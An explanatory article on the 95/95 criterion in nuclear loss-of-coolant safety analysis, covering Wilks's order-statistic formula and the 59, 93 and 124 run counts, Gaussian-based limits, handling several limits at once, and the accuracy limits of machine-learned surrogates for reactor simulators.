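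The same guide lets engineers work from a mean and a variance. If they can justify a Gaussian distribution, they may use the mean plus two standard deviations as the limit, with no confidence level required. A Gaussian's 95th percentile is only 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, and the NRC intended the extra margin to cover uncertainty about the distribution.

*Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, traces the second 95% to the German company GRS, which used a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks had published in 1941 for quality control in factories. As the method spread, regulators began to ask for an explicit confidence level. Germany's temperature limit is almost the same. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*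 (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives it as 1,200 °C, again with a probability of at least 95%.

### Why 59 runs are enough

Let q be the unknown 95th percentile of the simulator's output. If an engineer draws all the uncertain inputs at random and runs the simulator, the result has a 95% chance of being below q. The chance that n independent runs all fall below q is 0.95ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{largest of } n \text{ runs} > q) = 1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

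The probability that the largest of n independent runs exceeds the 95th percentile of all possible results is 1 − 0.95^n. This is at least 0.95 when n is at least log 0.05 / log 0.95, or 58.4. With 58 runs the probability is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%. The largest of 59 runs is therefore a one-sided tolerance limit, meaning that with 95% confidence, at least 95% of all possible results lie below it.

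The derivation works for a distribution of any shape as long as the output is continuous, so that each run has exactly a 5% chance of exceeding q.

An engineer with more runs can use the second-largest result instead. This fails to exceed q if no run exceeds q or if exactly one does, so the confidence is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n} - n\,(0.05)\,0.95^{\,n-1}$$

which reaches 95% at n = 93. The same number applies to a two-sided interval from the smallest run to the largest. In terms of the slots between sorted values, that interval leaves out one slot at each end, while the second-largest run leaves out two at the top. Every slot has the same distribution of probability, so only the number left out matters. Leaving out three slots takes 124 runs.

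### What the second percentage adds

With 19 runs, the largest result covers 95% of outcomes on average, the same guarantee that conformal prediction gives with 19 calibration cases. But there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the largest result lies below the 95th percentile. An engineer could honestly report it as a "95% limit", and the reader could not tell how likely it was to be too low.

Like any tolerance limit, a 95/95 limit gives both the share of outcomes it covers and the confidence that it covers that share, given the small number of runs. Neither a mean with a variance nor a 95% interval alone includes that confidence. Requiring it makes the limit higher. The largest of 59 runs, for example, covers 98.3% of outcomes on average.

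A regulator could instead merge both uncertainties into one probability, as a prediction interval does. Mendizábal Sanz prefers to keep them separate, mainly because the requirement is then stricter at the same 95% level.

The first 95% is also a probability given that the accident has happened, so it does not mean that a reactor has a 5% chance of overheating. Mendizábal Sanz argues that 95% can be enough because the analysis assumes an unusually severe accident and regulators set the temperature limit well below the point where damage begins.

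### What a Gaussian assumption gains and risks

If the output is Gaussian, an engineer can calculate the limit from the mean and the standard deviation, s, of the runs:

$$\text{limit} = \bar y + k\,s$$

For a 95/95 limit, k is 2.02 with 59 runs and falls towards 1.645 as the number of runs grows. The NRC's factor of two therefore gives 95% confidence with about 65 runs or more, but 20 runs need a factor of at least 2.38.

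Suppose the simulator's output is Gaussian with a mean of 850 °C and a standard deviation of 100 °C. The true 95th percentile is then 1,014 °C. If many engineers each made their own set of runs, their limits would vary as follows:

| 95/95 limit | Average (°C) | One limit in 20 is above (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of 59 runs | 1,081 | 1,163 |
| Second-largest of 93 | 1,061 | 1,117 |
| Third-largest of 124 | 1,053 | 1,098 |
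| Mean + 2.02 s, 59 runs | 1,051 | 1,090 |

All four fall below 1,014 °C at most 5% of the time. Assuming a Gaussian distribution helps about as much here as 65 extra runs. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found the same excess for the largest of 59 runs, which averaged 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, 41% more than the 1.645 of the true 95th percentile.

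The Gaussian limit can be too low when the output has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian. For the exponential distribution from the first section, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the 95th percentile is 3.00. The Gaussian limit from 59 runs averages slightly less than that and reaches 3.00 in fewer than half of all samples, so its actual confidence is below 50% instead of the stated 95%. The largest of 59 runs still exceeds 3.00 with a probability of 95.2%.

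A standard test for Gaussian shape offers little protection against wrongly treating data as Gaussian, because it assumes they are Gaussian unless there is enough evidence against it. Mendizábal Sanz argues that safety work should instead require evidence that the data are Gaussian before assuming so.

### Random runs and correct inputs

Wilks's method requires the runs to be independent random draws and the inputs to have the right distributions, but it doesn't assume a particular shape for the output's distribution.

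Wilks's method requires independent runs, which rules out some popular ways of saving computer time. Latin hypercube sampling, for example, spreads the draws evenly over the range of each input. This often gives a better estimate from the same number of runs, but the runs are no longer independent, and Mendizábal Sanz advises against combining it with Wilks's method. An engineer also can't simply drop runs that crash, because if the simulator crashes mostly in severe accidents, the 59 that finish are not a random sample.

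Errors in the assumed input distributions cause errors in the limit. For instance, input distributions that are too narrow might give the simulated temperatures in the example a standard deviation of 80 °C instead of 100 °C. The chance that the largest of 59 runs exceeds the true 95th percentile would then fall from 95% to 69%. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) describes a check that shifts the assumed input distributions and estimates how the 95th percentile changes, without new simulator runs.

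US rules require engineers to search the possible sizes and locations of the break for the most severe case, so they do not assign distributions to these inputs. They then draw the other inputs at random for that case.

The simulator can also be wrong about the physics, and then all 59 runs share the error. To estimate this error, the NRC asks for comparisons between the simulator and experiments at different scales. Most test facilities are much smaller than a reactor, so engineers must justify applying the results to a full-size reactor.

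### Safe designs that fail and repeated attempts

The scatter in the table is the main practical objection to using 59 runs. Suppose a design exceeds the legal limit in only 1% of simulated accidents, well below the 5% allowed. It still has a 45% chance of failing the test, because it fails if even one of the 59 runs exceeds the limit.

The simplest response is to do more runs. With 124 runs and the third-largest result as the limit, the same design fails only 13% of the time. For the same type of accident, *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, from the French nuclear safety institute, instead combines ranked results with resampling to estimate the percentile more precisely. However, a bootstrap limit is approximate and lacks the exact guarantee of Wilks's formula.

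A third reply is to run the simulator enough times to make the sampling error negligible. *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method* did this for a Korean reactor design and found that Wilks's limit was reliable but nearly 100 K above the true 95th percentile, even when the third-largest run set the limit. For a Gaussian output, the third-largest of 124 runs is on average only 0.4 standard deviations above the 95th percentile, so a gap this large suggests a very wide distribution, a long upper tail or an unlucky sample.

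Mendizábal Sanz sees the scatter partly as an advantage for the regulator, because it tends to push the results towards the limit. But it also gives an operator whose design has failed a reason to try another random sample. If the true 95th percentile is exactly at the legal limit, one set of 59 runs has a 4.8% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five sets passes is 22%. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the seed, the number that starts the computer's random sequence, or by checking that the operator did not choose it.

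### Three limits at once

The US regulation sets numerical limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. Meeting each limit with 95% probability does not ensure a 95% probability of meeting all three, since different runs may break different limits. The NRC's guide lets engineers consider temperature alone if they can show that meeting its limit ensures that the other two are met with at least the same probability.

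If they can't, Mendizábal Sanz describes several solutions, which need very different numbers of runs:

| Method for three limits | Runs |
|---|---|
| Test each limit separately, at 98.3% probability and 98.3% confidence | 244 for each |
| Take a largest value for each quantity, setting aside one run each time | 124 |
| Divide each result by its limit and keep the largest ratio in each run | 59 |

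Abraham Wald published the 124-run method in 1943. The engineer takes the largest temperature and removes the run that produced it, then takes the largest oxidation value from the remaining runs and removes that run too. Finally, the engineer takes the largest hydrogen value from the runs that are left. The method needs 124 runs because each of the three maximum values uses up one run.

The ratio method reduces the three quantities in each run to one number, the largest ratio of a quantity to its limit. If that number is below 1, the run meets every limit. If all 59 runs meet every limit, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of accidents would meet all three. 59 runs would also be enough for ten limits. This fully answers the objection for a pass-or-fail decision, although the method gives looser bounds on the individual quantities than Wald's method does.

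### Faster substitutes for the simulator

A machine-learned surrogate can produce thousands of results in the time the simulator needs for one. Surrogates are older than the 59-run practice. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, describes the method that NRC developed for the 1988 rule. In the method's first application, engineers fitted a simple formula to simulator results, using the seven inputs that most affected the cladding temperature, and sampled from the formula. Wilks's method later replaced such formulas because it works with the original simulator.

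*AI-driven Uncertainty Quantification & Multi-Physics Approach to Evaluate Cladding Materials* (2025) applies the older pattern to a very small reactor. It covers four cladding materials, each in normal operation and in a loss-of-coolant accident. For each of the eight cases, the simulator ran 50 times with a 5% uncertainty in two elastic properties of the cladding. A polynomial fitted to those runs generated 10,000 samples.

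The best polynomial was first-order, a constant plus a weighted sum of the two inputs. If those inputs are Gaussian, so is the polynomial's output, and a formula gives its quantiles without sampling. The 10,000 samples add no information about the simulator to the original 50 runs. The largest output from 50 independent random runs, used directly, would be an upper limit on the 95% quantile with 92% confidence.

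Other surrogates predict more than one number. *Kriging measure-valued data with sparse observations* (2025) uses six inputs to predict the distribution of temperatures at 100 points on selected fuel rods, at the moment when the hottest point reaches its maximum. Kriging, also called Gaussian-process regression, interpolates between simulator runs, and its predictions are usually least uncertain close to those runs. An engineer can read any quantile from the predicted distribution, but its 95% quantile is the temperature that 95% of the points stay below in one accident. The legal limit applies to the hottest point, and the 95% in the 95/95 criterion refers to possible accidents.

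Wu (2026) compares a polynomial, a deep neural network and a network with physical equations built into its training. All three predict temperatures in the wall of the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water. They are all fast enough to use during an accident.

### The error that more runs leave behind

Running the surrogate thousands of times reduces the sampling error but does not make the surrogate more accurate. In a typical example from *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification of a risk measurement from a thermal-hydraulic code* (2019), a surrogate built from 1,000 runs of the French simulator CATHARE explained 92% of the variance in peak cladding temperature when each run was predicted from a fit to the others. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Fuel Peak Cladding Temperature* reports about 90% for a neural network trained on a Korean simulator.

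In the example with a standard deviation of 100 °C, the unexplained 8% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 28 °C. If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, the surrogate's outputs have a standard deviation of only 96 °C and a 95th percentile of 1,008 °C instead of 1,014 °C. Sampling adds an error of about 2 °C with 10,000 surrogate runs and 0.2 °C with a million. A limit based on the million runs would therefore be precise but almost certainly too low. The shortfall could be much larger if the surrogate is least accurate for the hottest accidents, which are usually rare in its training data.

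Mendizábal Sanz notes that the second percentage becomes unnecessary with so many runs that take little compute, and writes the criterion for surrogates without it. That version also leaves out the surrogate's own error because it assumes the error is small. An engineer has to verify this assumption with simulator runs that were not used to build the surrogate.

One remedy is to add randomly drawn errors to the surrogate's outputs, like the nested sampling used for the power plant. That restores the missing spread but requires a good model of the errors. A bound that works for any distribution treats the two parts separately. Let Y be the simulator's result, Y* the surrogate's and D = Y − Y* the error. For any temperatures a and d,

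$$P(Y > a + d) \;\le\; P(Y^* > a) + P(D > d)$$

The engineer can split the 5% equally, allowing 2.5% for each term on the right. Fast runs of the machine-learning model determine a almost exactly. For d, the engineer takes the largest error in a random set of held-out simulator runs. By Wilks's argument, 95% confidence requires 119 of these runs. Dividing the 5% differently changes this number, but it never falls below 59.

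So this bound needs at least as many simulator runs as using the simulator directly, and the limit it gives here is higher. With the 28 °C error, a + d averages about 1,110 °C, compared with 1,081 °C for the largest of 59 ordinary runs. Even a surrogate that explained 99% of the variance would give about 1,070 °C, while 124 ordinary runs give 1,053 °C.

Surrogates are more useful for problems that need far more simulator runs than a single limit does. *A differentiable PCA-GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (2026) infers the distributions of uncertain inputs from measurements in a test loop cooled by liquid lead-bismuth. The measurements have errors, including about 5% in the coolant flow. Engineers can also use a surrogate to search for the most severe break, then run the simulator 59 or 124 times for that break. The 95/95 limit for that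 break doesn't depend on the surrogate's accuracy, although a poor surrogate might have picked the wrong break.
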